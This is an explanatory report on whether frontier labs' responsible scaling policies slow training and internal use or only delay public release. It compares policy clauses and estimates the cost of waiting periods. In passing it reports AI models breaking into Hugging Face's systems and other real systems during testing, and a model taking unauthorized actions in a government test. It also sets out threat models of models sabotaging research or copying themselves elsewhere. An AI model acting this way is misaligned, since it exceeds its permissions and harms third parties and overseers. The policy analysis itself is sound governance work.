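# Do Responsible Scaling Policies Slow AI Development Inside the Labs, or Only Public Release?

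## What responsible scaling policies are and which stages of a model's life they can reach

A responsible scaling policy is a set of rules that an AI company writes for itself and publishes, linking dangerous abilities in its models to the safeguards it promises to have in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are also responsible scaling policies. All of them concern frontier models, the ones at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

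A responsible scaling policy can delay a company's product without slowing its research. Suppose a company must finish a misuse filter before it may sell a new model. Its researchers can still start training the next model, and they can use the unsold one to help them do it. If the company must instead finish its safeguards before it trains the new model, that model will not exist until the safeguards are ready. Whether these policies slow AI development therefore depends largely on the stage at which a company has agreed to stop, and on whether it does stop there. People inside the industry now argue openly about pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

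### The if-then form

Responsible scaling policies consist of conditional promises, which Anthropic (2026), in the post announcing the third version of its policy, called "if-then" commitments. A full commitment has four parts: a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability; an evaluation, which tests whether a model has reached that level; a safeguard that the company must then have; and a consequence if the company doesn't have it.

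Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

Anthropic tests whether a model can do that. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. It also checked how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Anthropic's policy at the time required testers to use versions of a model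 without the usual safety training, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge.

If the model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must protect it with what it calls ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. They also include vetting for users who need exemptions and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. The safeguards also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025.

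Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 until the company rewrote the document in February 2026, was the clearest about what would happen if a safeguard was missing. According to the steps METR quotes, Anthropic would first try quicker substitutes, such as blocking answers on the dangerous subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a weaker one. If the gap was in security, it would delete the weights and pause training of any model of equal or greater capability until the security was good enough.

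In practice, evaluation has been the difficult part of the scheme. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards anyway. Another company could have read the same results as permission to carry on, and it would have been hard to prove wrong.

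### How the policies spread

METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Anthropic's first version took effect on September 19 of that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The commitment therefore covered training a model as well as releasing it.

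OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, within a few months according to Anthropic. OpenAI's first framework set a stricter risk limit for deployment than for development. As METR quotes it in the March 2025 edition of its survey, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower, but could continue developing one whose remaining risk was "high".

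In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit and agreed to publish policies of this sort, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the documents, lists the remaining signatories. As of that date, 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

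The twelve documents vary widely. Cohere, which sells to businesses, writes mostly about harms such as malware and discriminatory output, and much less about catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to early June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It judged that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

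The companies wrote these rules voluntarily and can rewrite them. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and the ninth, version 3.4, was still in force at the start of December. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the state lets them design the practices themselves.

### A model's life, and where a gate can stand

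A frontier model passes through roughly seven stages.

1. Researchers run small experiments, training many little models to learn which methods and which data are worth using on a large one.
2. Pretraining follows. This is the first and largest training run, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data.
3. Later training makes the raw model useful. Engineers reward it for good answers and finished tasks, and teach it to refuse harmful requests.
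4. A small group inside the company begins to use the model, partly to see what it can do.
5. Staff across the company take it up for real work. They have it write code, run experiments and analyze results, sometimes with little supervision.
6. Selected customers or partners get access. Microsoft's policy, for example, allows for a phase in which only defined groups of trusted users have a new model.
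7. The company opens the model to the public.

Real projects don't follow the listed order exactly. Companies evaluate half-trained versions, and they may keep training a model after its release. But the order is accurate enough to show where a gate can go. A gate is a condition that a company must meet before an activity may start or continue. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it, which covers the two stages of use by staff. External deployment, or release, begins with the first outside customer.

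| Where the gate stands | What has to wait | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The more capable model itself | Small experiments, and all work with existing models |
| Internal deployment | Staff use of the new model, including research on its successor | Training of the successor with older tools |
| External deployment | Customers' access, and the revenue from it | Training, and every use inside the company |

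Only the gates on training and internal deployment directly affect the development of more capable systems. A gate on release can affect it only indirectly, for instance through lost revenue.

The published policies restrict different stages of a model's life for different reasons. Under its policy, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, must restrict deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security. This makes sense because a capable model can be stolen as soon as training produces it, whereas users can misuse it only after it is deployed.

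OpenAI's current framework sets requirements by severity. At its High threshold, safeguards against misuse must be ready before deployment, while at its Critical threshold, the company needs safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. For biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical means it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Google DeepMind's policy has an explicit but narrow restriction on internal use. If a model reaches the threshold for automating machine-learning research, a review must come before large-scale internal deployment as well as before release.

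In METR's December 2025 tally, all twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. These counts give only a rough comparison, because the eight policies differ a good deal in force. NVIDIA's is counted for a general mention of mechanisms to pause development "when necessary", with no stated trigger. Internal deployment is not a separate item among the nine common elements METR lists.

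### Why use inside the company matters more as AI does more of the research

Each new frontier model exists first inside its developer. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization Apollo Research, expect developers to keep some of the most capable systems in-house permanently. The version that staff use may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version on sale. Stix and colleagues concede that outsiders know very little about any of this.

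Internal use matters for the pace of development because models can write the software that trains other models, help design chips, and generate and sort training data. As early as 2024, Google was using AI to produce more than a quarter of its new code. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive workers a company has, so a firm that automates their work gains an advantage it can use to get further ahead. Stix and colleagues argue that this gives the leading firms a reason to sell less of their AI and keep more for their own use. If they did, a policy that restricted only release would miss the strongest models.

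How much a limit on internal use slows a laboratory depends on how much AI adds to its research. If AI help raises research output by a tenth, a rule that removed all of that help would reduce output by about 9 percent. If AI help triples output, the same rule would reduce it by two thirds. An internal gate on one new model would reduce output by less in either case, because staff could fall back on older models. Still, the same gate could seriously slow the second laboratory while causing only minor inconvenience in the first.

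Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of researchers and engineers, is also relevant to every other danger in the policies. Anthropic says one reason it has a threshold for such research is that this research alone could speed up capabilities so much that the other threats the company lists, including biological weapons, develop very quickly. Amodei's proposals for legislation include "speed limits" on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones in turn.

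### How a model can do harm before anyone releases it

Most AI safety testing developed around public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this approach is modeled on the wrong industries. Carmakers crash-test a car before selling it because the danger falls mainly on the buyer. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens take precautions long before they have anything to sell, because the danger starts when they hold the material. METR gave three reasons for treating powerful AI more like the pathogens.

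Tests that a company runs just before release come too late for three risks. Somebody may steal the weights. Employees may misuse the model, and they may have access to versions without the restrictions placed on customers. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or while staff are using it, and sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. METR wanted companies to keep these pre-release tests, which can prevent a great deal of misuse by customers, but also to test earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use.

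When METR wrote this, the argument was largely about the future. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that existed only inside OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that some of their models had also got into real systems during testing before release (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

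Models can reach the formal thresholds at this stage too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, includes a review that comes before internal deployment. For several kinds of misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend), the report rates catastrophic harm through customers' use as unlikely compared with harm through use inside the company.

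Theft is harder to undo than the other dangers. A company can end misuse by customers by taking a model off the market, and it can end the risks of internal use by stopping its staff from using the model. But METR points out that once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if the company never trains or runs the model again. The remedy is strong security, but Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND which found that protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible". If a company cannot protect a model from the thieves it expects, it can delete the weights after training and hope that nobody has copied them, or it can delay the training.

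## What would count as slowing capability development

By late 2026 the usual word for deliberately slowing AI development was "pacing", but people used it to mean quite different things. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that "no one knows what that means", and that as a result opponents attack measures supporters don't want, while supporters promise benefits that would never arrive. The claim that responsible scaling policies do or don't slow AI development is just as unclear unless one specifies what gets slower.

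### Four meanings of "slowing"

At least four different things go by the name:

- Later release: customers get a finished model later than the company planned.
- A later training run: the company starts to train its next large model later.
- Slower research: between runs, the company finds improvements at a lower rate.
- A later date for the whole field: more time passes before any developer reaches a given capability.

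These often go together, but each can happen without the others.

Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, is close to a pure case of delayed public release. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic began using the first version internally on February 24 and still hadn't released the model to the public four months later.

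A lab can delay a training run while its research continues. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that this did not affect the availability of its current models. Researchers can keep testing ideas during the delay and use what they learn in the postponed run, which should then produce a better model than the November run would have. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls these unused improvements an algorithmic overhang and gives them as a reason not to block training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The next release may not be delayed either, if the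 lab uses the time to finish safety work that it would otherwise have done after training.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and other projects. This is a different kind of slowing, because having fewer people looking for capability improvements would probably have slowed research even if the run had started in November.

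Capability research can slow even if a lab trains and releases models on its usual schedule. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs shift computing power from capability research to other uses. In their example, capability research falls from 64 percent of a lab's computing power to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 percent to 51. Customers would get more service, and the lab could keep to its schedule, but each new model would improve less on the last. A lab could also reduce its service to customers without slowing capability development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab takes extra power for safety from the customers' share, capabilities arrive on the same dates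 as before, even if the increase is large.

Capability thresholds don't set the speed of research. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares a rule that blocks only dangerous models to a driver's plan to brake near the edge of a cliff, which lets him go as fast as he likes until then. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that responsible scaling policies include speed limits on development itself.

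*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean a delay, for the whole field, to "the time at which AIs at a given capability level are developed". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that one has to name the jurisdiction, since a capability can arrive later in the United States without arriving later in the world as a whole.

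This date can move even if a given lab changes nothing. If the leading developer can't get enough chips, the field reaches the next capability later, even if the lab in second place keeps every run, release and research project on schedule. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes a slowdown of this sort, which involves no safety policy. Ever larger orders of computing power take longer to fill, and labs find it harder to run experiments. A lab can also wait without delaying the field. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. The race started anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

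### The friction-only argument

On the friction-only view, the policies add cost or delay to activities that still go ahead. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The strict conditions in the policies attach to release.
2. Delayed release leaves research inside the company untouched.
3. The conditions on internal work have never stopped it.
4. Restraint by one company would not slow the field anyway.

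If the claims about release and internal work are all true, no policy has slowed the company that wrote it. The claim about the field is independent of them, and could be true even if every policy had greatly slowed the company that wrote it. If that claim is false but the rest of the argument holds, the policies were a missed opportunity.

Anyone can read a company's policy documents to check the premise that its strict conditions apply only to customers' access. The premise is false for that company if even one clause in force forbids training or internal use until a particular safeguard is ready and has a trigger that outsiders can recognize. It is true if every clause of that strength concerns customers' access.

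Anthropic's first policy covered training as well as release, so the question's premise is too simple for it. But Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* commits the company to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment, and delaying a release might be enough on a loose reading. The answer may also differ between versions of a policy.

To confirm that delaying a release does not affect research, we would need evidence that staff use of the unreleased model, the research budget and the date of the next training run all stayed the same while customers waited. Mythos meets the condition on staff use. Evidence that the company had moved researchers onto misuse filters, or had bought fewer chips because revenue came late, would count against the claim.

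A different rule could make the premise false by design. Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to improve later ones for a fixed time after training. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants this period to start only when the public gets the model. Each week a company delayed a release would then also delay the model's use in research by a week. Patel argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough for a public release should certainly not trust the model to help build its successor.

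**Have conditions on internal work ever stopped it?** Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that year after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Nolan attributes both pauses to the incidents and names no clause of either company's policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

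A defender of the friction-only view can therefore say that the hacks, not the policies, stopped the training. Refuting that would require a dated decision in which a company applied a condition from its policy and held up work it would otherwise have continued. The full record of internal reviews would confirm it if every review ended in approval on the planned date.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining is harder to classify. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, which works like a gate on training. But Anthropic announced the delay as a recent decision, and a company can drop such a decision more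 easily than a published rule.

The direct delay to the field from one company's pause can be no longer than that company's lead over its rivals. If the leading lab is two months ahead and pauses for six, the field loses two months, because the runner-up will have caught up by then. If a lab that is already behind pauses, the field loses no time. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long pause by one of them would delay the field little more than a short one, unless its rivals slowed down too.

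If a leading company slowed down, the rivals that learn from it might slow down too. Lifland and colleagues make a similar argument about countries. They argue that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models whose outputs they could train on. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which suggests that holding back would slow it at least somewhat. He also says that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices once job candidates start to choose Anthropic because of them. The premise would hold if rivals kept to the dates they had planned before the leader stopped, but not if a rival reached a capability later because it had less to copy or had adopted the same restraint.

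### The counterfactual problem

Most of these tests compare what a lab did with what it would have done, but nobody can observe the same frontier lab both with and without its policy. Even a public delay is hard to measure. The six weeks that Anthropic announced count from a November start date, for which outsiders have only the company's word. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose such a trick. That may be a reason to trust the announcement, but it doesn't measure the delay.

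A policy that never forced a lab to pause may still have slowed it down. Suppose a lab expects its next model to cross a threshold that requires much better security, so it builds the security before it starts training. When the model crosses the threshold, the lab doesn't have to stop, but training began months later than it would have without the policy. Conversely, a lab might invoke its policy to pause for a month when its new data center wasn't ready anyway, in which case the policy caused no delay.

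Comparisons over time don't solve this. ABC News reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier. Anthropic had a policy throughout, so the policy didn't prevent the acceleration, though it may have reduced it. Comparing companies is also hard, because they differ in chips, money and staff, and a company that writes a strict policy might have been careful without one.

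Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, and that outside auditors verify the figures. These reports would show a large cut to capability research. To attribute the cut to the policy, one would also need to know what the company had planned before it applied the rule.

### What a wait costs: an illustration

In a hypothetical example, a lab starts training a new generation of models each January and July. The January model is ready for customers on April 1 but its misuse filter isn't, so the release slips by eight weeks, to late May. The delay does not directly postpone the July training run, because the researchers already have the new model.

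Now suppose that the filter is ready on time, but that staff may not use the new model for research during its first *w* days. They carry on with the old one. The new model would make research *s* times as fast. In *w* days of waiting, the lab does an amount of research that would have taken only *w*/*s* days with the new model. The wait has therefore cost

*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days per generation.

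During a 60-day wait with *s* = 1.5, the lab does work that would otherwise have taken 40 days, so it loses 20 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses a little under 5 days.

| Speed with the new model (old model = 1) | Days lost, 14-day wait | Days lost, 60-day wait | Days lost, 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 40 | 60 |

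The loss is always shorter than the wait, however good the new model is. Häggström (2026), a fierce critic of the 14-day period that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, granted for the sake of argument in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that all progress stops during the wait. The loss over six generations would then be 84 days. With *s* = 1.5, it is 28 days.

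*s* can easily be set too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up researchers doesn't speed up research by the same factor. In his formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a new model doubled the lab's research labor while its chips stayed the same, *s* would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46. METR's estimate gives a similar figure. A doubling of speed over a year with two model generations implies a factor of about 1.4 per generation, if better models caused all of it. Tadepalli attributes more than half of the acceleration to other causes, mainly more computing power, which would make *s* smaller and reduce the progress lost by waiting.

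The formula also assumes that the next run starts when the research is ready. If the lab is waiting for chips or keeps to a fixed calendar, it will start the run in July anyway and train a somewhat weaker model. The formula further assumes that the old model remains available and is the best substitute. Gould and Bostock (2026) make the same point in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where they explain that their total is modest because research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

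Researchers can make the wait less disruptive by saving the tasks that the new model does best for afterward. They could also use unmonitored computers to break the rule, a weakness that Lifland sees in nearly every limit on research.

A more basic difficulty is that real labs save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, rather than producing one finished model every six months. annawang lists several possible starting points for the waiting period, including the first checkpoint and the last. If a 60-day wait starts at an early checkpoint and training continues for another two months, the wait ends before the model is finished and adds no delay. If the rule covers only large jumps in capability, staff might move through a series of slightly better models without ever having to wait.

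Faster development would have the opposite effect. The formula assumes that each wait ends before the next model arrives. If new models came every 30 days, a lab with a 60-day wait would always be working two generations behind. With *s* = 1.5 for each generation, it would do research at about 44 percent of the speed its newest model allowed, for as long as the rule lasted. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes rules of this kind, which let a lab use only models above a certain age for its research.

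## Conditions on training new models

For more than two years, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. OpenAI has a similar but shorter condition, and in August 2026 it slowed work on Astra because the model might meet it. The friction-only premise that strict conditions apply only to release is therefore false for OpenAI. It fits Anthropic's current policy much better than its old one.

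### The clauses side by side

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model at the Critical threshold needs during development. The company's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no capability threshold that automatically stops training. Anthropic "will delay" development in two situations, both of which depend on what its rivals are doing. In all other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause. The chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

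Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have expanded their frameworks since 2025, but their texts from that year show how much conditions on training can differ. Meta's framework called for stopping development if a model reached its critical risk level, meaning that the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. This requirement was firm but unlikely to apply, because a model that adds little to what other tools offer would not meet the test. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it may put further development on hold as part of its response to a model near a threshold. xAI listed shutting a system down among the steps it might take against an imminent threat, which is an emergency measure rather than a condition on training.

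| Company and text | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026) | A model needs stronger security than the company has | Training of any model at least as capable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "will pause" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (in force) | A model that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, plus either a clear lead or strong evidence that rivals contain the risk | Development and deployment, as needed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "will delay"; otherwise "would strongly consider" |
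| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | The Critical threshold | Development without sufficient safeguards | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "require" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A model near a threshold, with no adequate safeguard available | Deployment or further development | Internal governance councils | "may" |
| Meta, 2025 | A unique contribution to a catastrophic scenario that Meta cannot reduce | Development | Company leadership | "stop" |
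| xAI, August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious harm | The system concerned | xAI | "potentially" |

In every row the company judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred.

### OpenAI's Critical level

Only one of OpenAI's two thresholds, Critical, can delay training. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can, on its own, discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of heavily defended systems and turn those flaws into working attacks.

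When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not worked out which safeguards would be good enough at that level. It wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified them.

The clause became relevant sixteen months later, on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI therefore applied a condition from its policy to work in progress, which has never happened according to the friction-only view. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fully explain the decision, since Axios reports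 OpenAI's statement that Astra had no part in the break-in. The break-in did influence the wider slowdown, and OpenAI named both developments when it set out its new precautions on August 18.

OpenAI's two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. As of August 18, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, says the company delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened and tested its protections. By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had classified at that level.

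Taken literally, the 2025 wording would have required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had settled its standard. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating during those weeks. Either way, the clause delayed some training, and OpenAI decided how much training to delay.

The clause may not last, since Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. She put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 percent. If that applied to a whole training run, the same chips would do about a sixth less training in the same time, which would be friction in the strict sense.

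A later proposal would set conditions on many more training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal covers every frontier run of this type, whether or not the model is near a capability threshold. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star", offered its guidelines as a first attempt, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

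### Why weak security can stop a training run

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model from what it called containment risks, which come from merely possessing one and include theft. The policy's table of safety levels therefore had one column for the measures required to store a model's weights and another for those required to use the model inside or outside the company.

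The requirements in the storage column restrict training, because a company that must have a certain level of security to store a model may not train it until that security is in place.

Nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained, so Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin between the warning and the real danger.

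If a model trained with effective compute *C* shows no warning signs, the warning level must be above *C* and the danger level above 6*C*. The next test comes at 4*C*. If the model sets off the warning there, Anthropic can stop while the danger level is still at least 1.5 times higher. If the margin between the warning and danger levels were only threefold, the danger level might be just above 3*C*, and the training run could pass it before the next test.

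The policy set out what Anthropic would do after a warning:

1. If the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would activate it and continue training.
2. If it was not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the risk.
3. If the tests turned out to have been too cautious, it would write new ones and amend the policy before continuing.
4. If the model really was close to the danger level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
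5. If the model had already passed the danger level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once and decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic defined "scaling" broadly, as any general increase in its systems' capabilities, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. But the procedure stopped only training, so researchers could have kept looking for better algorithms during a pause.

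When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if scaling outpaces safety. In a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the pledge perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made clear that only one of its two kinds of safeguards, security, could hold up training. According to a footnote, Anthropic could continue training if its security was adequate, whether or not it had met its standard against misuse. Even under the strictest text that Anthropic has published, then, an unfinished misuse filter could delay a release but not the development of the next model.

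The ASL-3 security standard called for protection against criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others. Anthropic expected this to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. If it fell short, it could adopt a temporary substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. Anthropic thought these substitutes would make stronger restrictions rare.

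### How the condition loosened before 2026

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It was stricter than the earlier policy in one way, because Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold rather than only run tests chosen in advance.

But Anthropic replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how much more capable its models would soon become, saying the science was too immature to support a precise figure. It kept the fourfold interval between tests. Without a margin known to be larger than fourfold, that interval no longer ensures that a test will come before a model becomes dangerous. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the margin. It had also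 finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval for improvements made after training from three months to six.

In 2023 Anthropic promised that even states would be unable to steal an ASL-3 model "without significant expense". Version 2.2 of its policy also narrowed this security standard, which no longer covered state programs that single out Anthropic as a target.

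In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another condition on training. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level before it first trained a model that needed the third. It now said this requirement added needless complexity, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it activated the third level without having defined the fourth.

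In the same month as the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard. Until then, the only potential attackers the standard excluded were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every employee who had standing access to the systems that handle model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway.

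Each of these reasons is plausible, and Anthropic added some thresholds in the same period, including its first for automated AI research. Still, its revisions to the conditions on training mostly made them easier to meet. A company that sets its own conditions can always loosen them this way without announcing that it is abandoning them.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic announced a change to its commitments in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The company had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the new version, it wrote that it "cannot commit" to following on its own the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. It also removed the clause under which it would pause training if its security was inadequate.

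Anthropic gave three reasons in the post that accompanied the rewrite. Its ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards described in the old policy for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could comply easily, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

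These reasons rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

The new policy's provisions fall into groups that differ greatly in strength and are easy to confuse. The recommendations for the industry are the most ambitious. Anthropic recommends that a developer of a model that could automate AI research make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not steal the weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. A year earlier, a requirement like this would have been a condition on Anthropic's own training. It is now advice that the company tries to follow and promotes to others.

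Anthropic lists its public goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals have dates, and the company grades itself on them, but it states that they are not "hard commitments". One of the first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched them, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The old policy required security measures to be in place before training could continue, whereas Anthropic could meet this goal by starting research on them.

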